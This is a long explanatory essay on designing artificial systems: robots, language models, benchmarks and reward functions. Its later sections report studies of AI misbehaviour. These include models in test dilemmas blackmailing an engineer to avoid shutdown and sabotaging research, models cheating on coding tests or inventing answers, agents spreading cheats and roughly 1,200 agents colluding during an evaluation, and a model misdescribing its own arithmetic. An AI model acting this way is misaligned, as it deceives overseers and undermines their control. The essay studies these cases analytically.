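Agre and Horswill had to write down how eggs and whisks behave, but designers of newer household robots train neural networks to learn such regularities from examples. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence that controls wheeled robots with two arms. The model's training data included about 400 hours of these robots doing housework in about 100 homes, recordings of fixed robot arms in other homes and in laboratories, captioned pictures from the web, and spoken instructions. In the first stage of training, 97.6 percent of the examples came from sources other than the wheeled robots' housework.

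The researchers then tested the robots in three homes that were not in the training data, and report that the robots consistently succeeded at tasks such as putting dishes in the sink. However, the scores include partial credit. A robot earns one point for picking up each dish and another for putting it in the sink, so it would score 50 percent if it picked up all four dishes and dropped them on the floor.

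Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), a post on the company's website, gives its robot's success rates as 83 percent with familiar kinds of object and 94 percent with unfamiliar ones. The figures appear to come from a narrow test in two new kitchens, where the robot had to put away one named object out of five. Unfamiliar objects weren't necessarily easier to handle, because they only had to go in a drawer, while some of the familiar ones had to go in a sink. When recordings of fixed robot arms in other homes were left out of the training data, the success rate with unfamiliar objects fell from 94 percent to 31.

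Black and colleagues also varied the number of training locations from three to 104 and tested the resulting models in mock kitchens and bedrooms. Performance generally improved with more locations. With all 104, the model did about as well as one trained on data from the test rooms.

The designers assumed that homes are similar enough for about a hundred of them, together with the other data, to represent the rest. They also chose the chores, labelled the steps by hand, and tested the robots on chores they had practised elsewhere. People still supplied a great deal, but as examples rather than rules, so they did not have to foresee every kind of cupboard. However, nobody can tell by inspecting the network which regularities it has learned. One can check whether a new kitchen meets Toast's conditions before starting the program, but to find out whether π0.5 can open a particular drawer, one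 has to let it try. Unfamiliar handles were among its persistent problems.

It also sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away. Like Toast, it chooses its next step mainly from what it can currently see. Toast's eggs can't return to an earlier state, but a drawer can be opened and closed again, so a robot with little memory can easily repeat itself.

π0.5 provides some evidence about plans as well. It first produces a short instruction in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then about a second of movement. Vera and Simon would certainly call the instruction a symbol. When the researchers left out this step but kept such instructions in the training data, the robot still did better than every other version except the full one. It did significantly worse when they removed the instructions from training too. Much of the benefit therefore came from learning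 with the instructions rather than from producing them on the job.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later model from Physical Intelligence. A larger test came from another company, Figure, in September 2026. Adcock (2026), who runs Figure, says that it rented 30 homes around San Francisco and did no new training for them. Its robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 percent, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). With the same hardware and chore data, but without broad earlier training, they succeeded in only 9 percent. Figure is also paying people to film themselves doing chores, as Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore*, so its robots will increasingly learn the customs of those people.

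General-purpose models can also control robots, but they may misread a scene that they would handle well if it were described in writing. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they read about the situations, but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, though the researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. A robot has to find the knife and the toddler in its camera images, whereas the writer of a description has already picked them out, just as the people who typed formulas into GPS had already picked out the letters and connectives.

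## Language models: predicting behaviour from the training task

In its basic form, a language model is a neural network that takes in a piece of text and gives a probability for each word that might come next. To write a reply, a program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Simon's three terms fit this system quite well. The goal is to predict the next word with as little error as possible. During training, the outer environment is the training text, most of it from the internet. Later, it is whatever users type and tools such as search engines return. The inner environment is the network, whose billions of numerical values come from training rather than from a designer.

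For a text of T words, the error, or loss, is

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁; θ).

Here θ stands for the network's learned values, and p is the probability the network gave to wₜ, the word that came next. The "words" are often parts of words. With natural logarithms, a word given a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and a word given a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6.

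Suppose "the cat sat on the" continues with "mat" six times in ten in the training text and with "floor" the other four. A network that gives these words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67, while one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.98, although it also ranks "mat" first. The loss is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies in the text. A network without limits would therefore reproduce the statistics of its training text, and an observer would learn nothing about networks from it, just as an observer of "economic man" learns only about his circumstances.

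### Dials that point the way

In his fifth chapter, Simon describes design as a cycle of generating candidates and testing them against the requirements. Training looks similar at first. It starts with random values, measures the loss on a batch of text, changes the values, and repeats these steps many thousands of times.

The comparison fails because the test does much more than accept or reject a candidate. Calculus shows which way to change each value to reduce the loss, and training then moves all of them a small step:

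θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where ∇L is the list of slopes, one for each value, and η sets the size of the step. Someone who changed one value at a time would need a billion tests to find a billion slopes. The standard method, backpropagation, finds them all for about three times the work of a single test. This is more like Simon's faulty safe, whose dials click at the correct setting, than like trying combinations at random. Each dial in effect points the way it should turn. But the dials also affect one another, so what they show is reliable only for a small turn.

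Training also resembles means-ends analysis, except that people had to write GPS's table of connections, whereas calculus supplies the slopes.

Simon's cycle better describes the work around training. Engineers try different network designs and mixtures of text in small runs, and keep the ones that give the lowest loss. They never choose the learned values themselves, and they usually can't explain why a particular value is 0.37, whereas an architect can usually explain why a wall is where it is. In this respect the engineers resemble the early farmers who bred maize, whom Simon also counted as makers of artifacts.

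### Ciphers and temperatures

If the goal and the training text shape a network so strongly, we should be able to predict some of its mistakes without looking inside. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used John Anderson's rational analysis, which explains behaviour from a goal, an environment and limits on computing. For a language model, these are the training task, the training text and the design of the network. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds and has to find them again, has a better spatial memory than the related scrub jay, which depends much less on buried seeds. McCoy and colleagues hoped to explain the strengths and weaknesses of language models in the same way.

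They predicted that models would do better on tasks that are common in internet text than on equally simple rare ones. They also predicted that models would do better when the correct answer is likely text, and that a likely question would help too, but less. Probability should not matter in the tasks they chose, because each has a fixed rule and one right answer. In a shift cipher, for example, the writer moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. A shift of thirteen, known as rot-13, is common online because people use it to hide spoilers.

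GPT-4's accuracy followed the predictions:

| Task | More probable case | Less probable case |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13, likely or unlikely answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing the order of words, likely or unlikely answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin, common or rare version | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding in rot-13, likely or unlikely input | 21% | 11% |

The unlikely sentences were shuffled strings such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The wrong answers were often fluent sentences. With a shift of twelve, which is over a hundred times rarer online than a shift of thirteen, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but made a mistake when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

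Bayes' rule explains why likely answers win. Choosing the most probable output for a given input is the same as choosing the output that maximizes

P(input | output) × P(output).

Suppose the input is a coded message whose correct decoding is an odd sentence, and an ordinary sentence, 100 times as common in text, would look similar in code. If the network has learned the cipher imperfectly, it may in effect assign a 90 percent chance that the odd sentence would produce this message and a 1 percent chance that the ordinary one would. Multiplying each chance by the sentence's relative frequency gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the odd sentence and 0.01 × 100 = 1 for the ordinary one, so the ordinary sentence scores higher. If the network had learned the cipher perfectly, the 1 percent would be zero and the odd sentence would score higher however rare it was.

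The training task and text predict which way a network's errors will go, but the network makes these errors only if it also has limits. Simon's bridge reveals its own materials when overloaded, whereas GPT-4's errors at its limits revealed a good deal about its outer environment, because it fell back on the most common text.

McCoy and colleagues argued only that some cases are harder for models than others, not that models can't do them. They didn't prompt the models to work step by step, and they left out the further training that developers use to make a model follow instructions. They compared the mismatch between a model's training and its use to human back pain, which biologists partly attribute to a spine that evolved for walking on four legs.

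### When the model writes out its working

Reasoning models, which developers train to write long private reasoning before they answer, did much better. In 2024 the same five researchers repeated their tests with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It improved most on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But it was still more accurate on likely examples, and wrote less reasoning for them. In another study that year, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy had GPT-4 decode shift ciphers one step at a time, and its accuracy still ranged from 26 to 70 percent depending on how likely the answer was.

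Writing out the steps probably helps because it replaces one unfamiliar task with many familiar ones. Few people post messages encoded with a shift of twelve letters, but the alphabet appears in order often in the training text.

The best-known tests of 2025 and 2026 used unfamiliar puzzles instead of ciphers. In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, a test devised by the French researcher François Chollet, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. The organizers keep the test puzzles private so that models can't memorize the answers. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), each puzzle in the second version was solved by at least two untrained members of the public. The winning score in the 2025 competition was 24.03 percent. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports a winning score of 91.25 percent for 2026. Outside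 the competition, ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8 percent.

A model can therefore solve many problems whose answers appear nowhere in its training text. This is evidence against the view that models can only repeat common text, which McCoy and colleagues had not claimed. The effect of probability may still exist, because it can be measured only where a model makes mistakes, and GPT-6.2 makes few on these puzzles. The puzzles may also be more familiar than they look. Each has a new rule, but developers can train their models on published puzzles of the same kind.

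### One model, two scores

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it in as few moves as possible. People can solve all the games, but in the spring the best models scored under 1 percent. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, studied 160 attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and traced the low scores to three recurring kinds of error, as The Decoder reports in *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

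OpenAI then found that some of its models' trouble came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the games and controls what it can remember between moves. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some short notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of dropping it, the score of its GPT-5.6 Sol model on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote only a sixth as much.

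ARC Prize now reports results for both kinds of setup. In the standard one, the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The other, the "provider adapter", preserves the model's private reasoning and summarizes long conversations, using features that the developer built for its own models. The scores can be very different:

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
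| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and most of the others come from Faisal. ARC Prize gives a single score for Claude Fable 5.2, which must come from the adapted setup if Faisal's lower figure for the standard one is right. GPT-6.2 Astra, which reached 100 percent in November, ranks first with the adapted setups, but Claude Fable 5.2 leads it by about eleven points on the standard one.

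The setup also changes how much extra reasoning helps. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2 percent with reasoning effort set to "none", 17.5 percent at low effort and 62.7 percent at the maximum. With the adapter, it never scored below 96.7 percent, even at "none". If "none" means that the model does no private reasoning, then keeping such reasoning can't explain the difference at "none", and most of it must come from how the adapter handles the rest of the history.

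### Whose memory is it?

Both GPT-6 Astra and the harness, the software it ran in, contributed to its score of 99.9 percent. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the figure simply as the model's score, while The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits the harness. But the harness can't produce a high score by itself, since the older GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3 percent with much the same two settings, though on a different set of games.

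In Simon's terms, whether the setup belongs to the outer or the inner environment depends on where we draw the boundary; it isn't the goal, which is the same in both cases. If we draw the boundary around the network's learned values, the setup is part of the outer environment, and the adapter makes the surroundings easier to work in, as clear labels in a kitchen make cooking easier. If we draw it around everything that acts in the game, the setup is part of the inner environment, and a difference in play must come from inside because the game hasn't changed. Calling the setup the interface, because it controls what passes between network and game, doesn't tell us which side it belongs on, since for Simon the interface is the whole artifact.

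Whether the test setup counts as part of the system or part of its surroundings depends on what is being compared. A researcher comparing two networks should hold the setup fixed and treat it as part of the surroundings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended its standard setup on these grounds. But that setup doesn't suit every model equally. OpenAI trains and sells its models with their earlier reasoning available, so the standard setup tests them in surroundings they weren't fitted to, like a sundial made for Phoenix and used in Boston. A customer who wants to know what a product can do should count the setup as part of the product.

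The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people. About 500 members of the public played the games to set the human standard, and they could remember their earlier moves. Memory can be treated as part of either the inner or the outer environment, but it should be treated the same way for the person and the machine. On this comparison, ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of the levels.

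ARC Prize still has reason to keep the standard setup, since a really general intelligence should be able to decide what to write down. GPT-6 Astra was already quite good at this. It invented a compact notation for its notes, in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" recorded a sequence of changes to parts of a game. Such notes are close to symbols in Newell and Simon's sense.

In a third setup, called PRO-LONG, the model could also write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and one for predicting the guards' patrols. The model thus built part of its own surroundings as it played. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the human players had no such tools, or even a scratch pad.

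### Machine behaviour

In *Machine behaviour* (2019), Iyad Rahwan and colleagues had already proposed a wider research programme of observing AI systems in their surroundings. They began with Simon's question of whether there can be a science of artificial things, and suggested studying intelligent machines as biologists study animals, as a class of actors with their own patterns of behaviour. They borrowed four questions from the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen: what mechanism produces a behaviour, how it develops in the individual, what function it serves, and how it evolved. For a language model, the second question is about training, and the fourth is partly about which designs and data developers copy from earlier models.

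The programme is useful when outsiders can observe how a company's network behaves but can't inspect the network itself. It also fits a part of Simon's book that Holme and Tsvetkova think readers often misunderstand. They point out that Simon wanted researchers to study how people design and actually use artifacts, as well as what the artifacts are for.

In such a study, researchers can mistake the effects of the harness for the nature of the model. On ARC-AGI-3, someone who watched GPT-5.6 Sol only through the standard harness could easily have concluded that it was unable to learn from experience. Researchers therefore have to describe the harness as carefully as the model, and if possible try more than one harness.

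Other researchers want to design the larger system. In *Towards Open Complex Human—AI Agents Collaboration System for Problem-Solving and Knowledge Management*, a position paper, Wu and Or (2025) name Simon among the pioneers they draw on and discuss means-ends analysis as a general framework for problem solving. They represent collaboration between people and AI systems with Petri nets, diagrams that show which steps must finish before others can start, and explicitly model the interfaces between participants. They also criticize an existing evaluation method that classifies each collaboration as led by people, led by AI, or shared. They say that in practice a collaboration can change type as the task and the participants' expertise change. An evaluator who draws the boundary at the start may therefore have to redraw it later.

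Shen, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, have a similar aim for companies. They cite Simon's work on near-decomposability and Rahwan's article. Their framework has one model of an organization's aims, rules and responsibilities and another of the physical site where work happens, such as a factory. A third component translates aims into constraints and feasible actions, and results from the site into information that managers can use. This is close to Simon's idea of an interface. But they also warn that one decision may change the conditions for later ones, and that its effects may be delayed. If this happens often, the system isn't nearly decomposable.

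These are mostly proposals about how to organize such systems. Shen and colleagues illustrate their framework with three industrial case studies, but comparing it with ordinary methods at the same companies would give stronger evidence that it helps.

### Is the inside simple?

Simon's hypothesis about the ant and the beach could also apply to a language model and its text. A bare program that defines and trains the network takes only a few hundred lines of code, but the trained network has billions of learned values, which hardly seems simple.

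If we count the learned values as surroundings, as Simon did with human memory, the inner environment is the few hundred lines of code, and the hypothesis is again true almost by definition. But this is an odd way to describe a finished model, because its values usually stay fixed however many people use it. Like a chess master's patterns, the values are inner limits when we study a single conversation and a record of the text when we study training.

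The hypothesis also has a testable version. If most of a model's behaviour comes from its text, then networks with different built-in designs should behave much alike after training on the same text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss depended strongly on the number of learned values, the amount of text and the amount of computation, but only weakly on details such as whether a network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide. The basic type of network did matter. An older type, which must compress everything it has read into a fixed set of numbers, predicted words near the beginning of a passage about as well as the modern type, but predicted later words less well. In Simon's phrase, the inner system was showing through, here as a limit on memory, as it was in his human puzzle solvers.

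Solving puzzles doesn't always require many parameters, either. Faisal mentions a network with only 76 million, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 percent on the public ranking for ARC-AGI-2. This is far below the leading models' scores, but well above the score that won the 2025 competition on the private puzzles.

Researchers can study a network's internals to test whether its learned values carry out a simple rule. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a small network that they had trained to add numbers on a "clock" with 113 hours, where the count returns to zero after 112. They found that the network turned each number into angles and combined them with trigonometric formulas, a rule that can be written in a few lines. They had not given the network this rule, and its correct answers alone could not have revealed it, because ordinary addition on the same clock would have produced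 the same answers. The training task determines what counts as a good answer, but networks that give the same answers can compute them in different ways.

Anthropic researchers found a less tidy process in 2025 when they traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a full-sized language model. To add 36 and 59, one set of pathways estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the standard school method of carrying the 1. It had apparently learned to add through training to predict sums correctly, but learned to explain addition from people's explanations, so its account would have misled a user about its inner environment.

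In the same study, when the model wrote a rhyming couplet, it had often picked a possible rhyme, such as "rabbit", before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed that word inside the network, the line ended differently. So although training scores the network on predicting only the next word, the network can still prepare for words further ahead, because doing so makes the next word easier to predict.

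Such studies would be easier if networks were clearly near-decomposable, but a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. The Anthropic team first had to train a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the original, and then described that network's units instead of the original ones. They reported that the method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

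## Reward functions: the designer's assumptions about goals and surroundings

Someone who wants a machine to win a race or repair a program has to turn that goal into a numerical score, called a reward function. In reinforcement learning, the machine tries various actions, the reward function scores the results, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Training thus looks for a policy π, or rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the average total reward

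J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and H is the number of steps.

Training a machine with a reward function can go wrong in three ways. The reward may misstate the designer's goal. The training surroundings may differ from those in which people use the machine. And even if the reward is right, the machine may learn to pursue something else that happened to earn the same reward in training.

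### A boat race without a finish

OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people think the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the team assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and keep hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

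Suppose a full race takes two minutes and passes 40 targets, while a circle in the lagoon takes 7.5 seconds and hits three. In two minutes, the circling boat hits 48 targets.

The reward was wrong only because of where the targets were and how quickly they came back. If they had never reappeared, the boat would have had to move on to score more, and OpenAI's assumption might have held. A designer therefore can't judge a reward without knowing the surroundings. This mistake was as easy to notice as Dantzig's 200 bouillon cubes, and OpenAI thought a very small amount of human feedback on the boat's runs might have prevented it.

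*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* shows that even a careful designer usually cannot write a score that never favours the wrong behaviour. The paper calls two reward functions "unhackable" if no change of policy can raise the average total of one while lowering that of the other. If the machine can choose any policy, including policies that act partly at random, two reward functions that rank policies differently are unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward is useless as a guide.

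For example, suppose the designer cares only about laps finished, but the score is ten points per lap plus one per target. A boat that gives up one lap for eleven more targets raises its score but does worse at what the designer wants. If the designer makes a lap worth a hundred points, the boat needs 101 more targets to gain from giving up a lap, but that trade still exists in principle. The result is less discouraging in practice, because useful unhackable pairs exist when the machine has only a finite set of policies to choose from, and training may never find the bad trades that remain.

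### Trained in chats, used with tools

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a mismatch between how Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models and how people used them. Nearly all the training meant to prevent harmful behaviour consisted of conversations with a user, but people also used the models as agents that read email, run programs and use other tools on their own.

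In tests built around fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes behaved very badly as agents. Some blackmailed an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time on average across three tests that gave it opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research and frame someone for a crime.

The researchers concluded that the training probably hadn't accidentally rewarded such behaviour, because further reinforcement learning made the models they studied behave better. They think the training didn't cover these situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes many stories about dangerous AIs. In one test, the model misbehaved significantly more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour seemed to depend partly on playing the character it played in chats.

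The researchers also added tool descriptions to some of the training conversations and made the background instructions more varied. The tools were useless in those conversations, but the model's behaviour as an agent improved faster than with the plain conversations alone.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show how a machine can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. They used CoinRun, a simple video game where a character starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. A program generated many levels with different layouts, but the coin was always at the right-hand end.

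The researchers then put the coin in random places. The trained agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, going to the coin and going right had earned the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent remains competent in new surroundings but pursues a goal other than the intended one. An agent that kept falling into pits would instead show a failure of capability.

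A success rate alone may not show whether an agent is pursuing the coin. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The baseline was this high because even a character that ignores the coin will often run into it. The trained agent's small advantage may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

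Langosco and colleagues define the failure by comparing two explanations of what an agent does. Let τ be the agent's path through the game. The agent has misgeneralized if it earns little reward and, on average over its paths,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

Here p_agt(τ) is the probability of that path if the agent is pursuing some reward, and p_dev(τ) is its probability if the agent is a device that follows a rule without pursuing anything. This resembles Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's definition of purpose, which also depends on how an observer may interpret behaviour. Comparing the two probabilities doesn't necessarily reveal which goal the agent has. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall behind the coin, and the researchers needed further experiments to show that "move right" was the better explanation.

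In another of their experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When the researchers gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. This was a failure if they had wanted lines, but nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

An agent can also come to value a means for its own sake. One game rewarded an agent only for opening chests. Each chest required a key, and keys were scarce during training. When Langosco and colleagues made keys plentiful, the agent usually collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys earned it nothing.

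### What the designer had in mind

The training levels in CoinRun and the maze did not determine what the designer wanted, but the agents behaved as if they did. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a robot should treat its written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the surroundings the designer had in mind.

They imagine an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward for these three kinds of terrain. It doesn't occur to her that the robot might meet lava. The method assumes that she is more likely to write a reward if it produces behaviour she would like in the surroundings she has in mind:

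P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ(ξ)]).

Here w̃ is the list of weights she writes, with one for each kind of terrain, and w* is the list that would express what she really wants. M̃ is the world she has in mind. For a route ξ, φ(ξ) counts the squares of each terrain that the robot crosses, so w* · φ(ξ) is the route's true value to Alice. E is the average over the routes a robot would take in M̃ if it followed w̃, and β measures how good she is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then lets the robot reason backwards from what she wrote to what she wants:

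P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M̃) · P(w*).

M̃ contains no lava, so every route crosses zero lava squares and the lava weight in w* is always multiplied by zero. Changing that weight therefore has no effect on the first formula. The reward function Alice wrote gives the robot no evidence about lava, so the robot still has only its prior beliefs, P(w*).

Suppose these beliefs make a square of lava equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +1, for an average of −3. If crossing one square saves 2 points' worth of travel, the expected net result is −1, so the robot should go round. A robot that took the reward literally would read the missing weight as zero, expect to gain 2 points, and drive into the lava.

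Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own robot is more cautious, because it plans for the worst of the values it considers possible. If crossing the lava saved 4 points and the lava's average value was −3, a robot that used the average would expect to gain 1 and would cross, but theirs would plan for a loss of 6 and go round. They chose this rule because a robot that maximizes the average acts as if it were certain that lava was worth −3. A drawback is that their robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, and they give the example of a giant pot of gold.

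The researchers tested the method on simulated maps. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, while the test maps also had 5 percent lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for lava, which is unrealistic because anyone who builds a lava detector has already thought of lava. In a harder version, each terrain produced a typical pattern of 50 sensor readings. Alice's reward assigned 1 to the target, 0.1 to dirt and −0.2 to grass, and the researchers fitted it to 1,000 examples of these familiar terrains.

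The robots that reasoned about Alice's intentions entered the lava much less often than those that took her reward literally. Both kinds did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as target, dirt or grass, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target.

The method itself makes assumptions about the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, describes her as knowing the true reward implicitly, which may not be true of clients who disagree or change their minds. The method also requires information about which surroundings she had in mind, and it doesn't allow for systematic mistakes. The robot's candidate rewards, which are weighted sums of features, have to include something close to the true one, and the choice of candidates can decide the outcome. If the only candidate values for lava were −1, 0 and +1, the average would be zero, and a robot that used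 the average would cross the lava. Someone still has to foresee that unfamiliar things can be very bad, even if they don't foresee lava in particular.

The method also assumes that the reward works well in training, which wasn't true of the boat race. The boat went in circles in the game it was training on, so a robot that reasoned this way would conclude that OpenAI probably liked circling. OpenAI could avoid this by giving the robot a model of the race OpenAI had imagined, but it would then have to write that model. The obstacle in CoinRun is different, because the agent doesn't consult a reward function while it plays and so can't reconsider what the reward was meant to express.

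### How often models cheat

Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models, often on programming tasks scored by automatic tests. A model is "reward hacking" if it gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. People use the term for finished models as well as models in training.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, looked at leading models in early 2026 on tasks that take people more than eight hours. Its *Progress Report* (2026) states that the agent had cheated in at least 16 percent of the runs that appeared to succeed. This figure leaves out any cheating that METR missed.

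*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects several other figures. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of its attempts at an early version of one set of programming tasks. The software company Cursor had an AI model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a coding test, and the reviewing model judged that 63 percent of the successful solutions came from finding a known answer. The research group Transluce found flagrant or highly consequential misbehaviour in nearly 2 percent of recorded coding sessions by ordinary users.

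These percentages can't be averaged into one rate of cheating, because they measure different things. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, advises researchers to report how much opportunity a model had to inspect the tests and whether it still cheats after they close the loophole. Even similar tests may give different results. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which gave models 21 games with planted loopholes, found that a model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another.

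Comparisons within a single set of tests are more informative. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models eight kinds of task in which they could cheat. In one, the model had to complete a series of tasks, but one of the instruction files was empty. A model cheated if it invented an answer in the right format instead of reporting the problem. The leading models they tested were mainly from 2025, and every one cheated at least some of the time in most of the settings.

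They also compared four pairs of openly available models, before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In all four pairs, cheating increased after this training, by 32 to 170 percent. The increase averaged 301 percent on the coding tasks and 43 percent on the others. We would expect this if models learn to cheat on the programming problems they train on. But the training also makes models better at difficult tasks, and a model that can't get far with a task may not be able to cheat on it either.

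It is less clear whether more capable models cheat more. *SpecBench* (2026) compares models' results on tests they can see with hidden tests of the same requirements. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had some gap. But Rogero reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated on its main set of software tasks.

### How cheating spreads

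Most of these tests examine one agent at a time, but agents increasingly work in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. Vaid instructed the agents not to cheat, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

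Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid found that the difference came from a sentence in only the teams' instructions, which stated that the system would accept their code if it passed the tests they could see. When single agents got the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. The sentence was true, but it described a goal that conflicted with the rule against cheating, and many agents pursued that goal.

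Teams also shared a record of earlier work. Among agents who saw in it that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. The network's learned values were the same in every case, so the difference came from the surroundings.

Vaid considers whether agents treat the record as permission or simply learn from it a method that works. There is evidence for both. Agents copied the cheat much more often when the record labelled it as accepted, which suggests that they took the record as permission. But most copied it even when the record labelled it as rejected, which suggests that the method was useful in itself.

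In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one cheater and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. Over the next few rounds, cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. But when the agents in these networks moved on to a second problem, none of them cheated.

Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This result may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The experiments also used only programming problems with a single faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat.

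Agents may be in contact even when the people testing them believe otherwise. During an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation were helping one another cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes the findings of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. OpenAI had misjudged the outer environment, which for each agent included many of the others, so the agents' results weren't independent evidence of what a single agent could do.

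### Better rewards, varied training and monitoring

Developers can reply that these are ordinary engineering faults and that better specifications, more varied training and monitoring will reduce them. Much of the evidence supports this reply.

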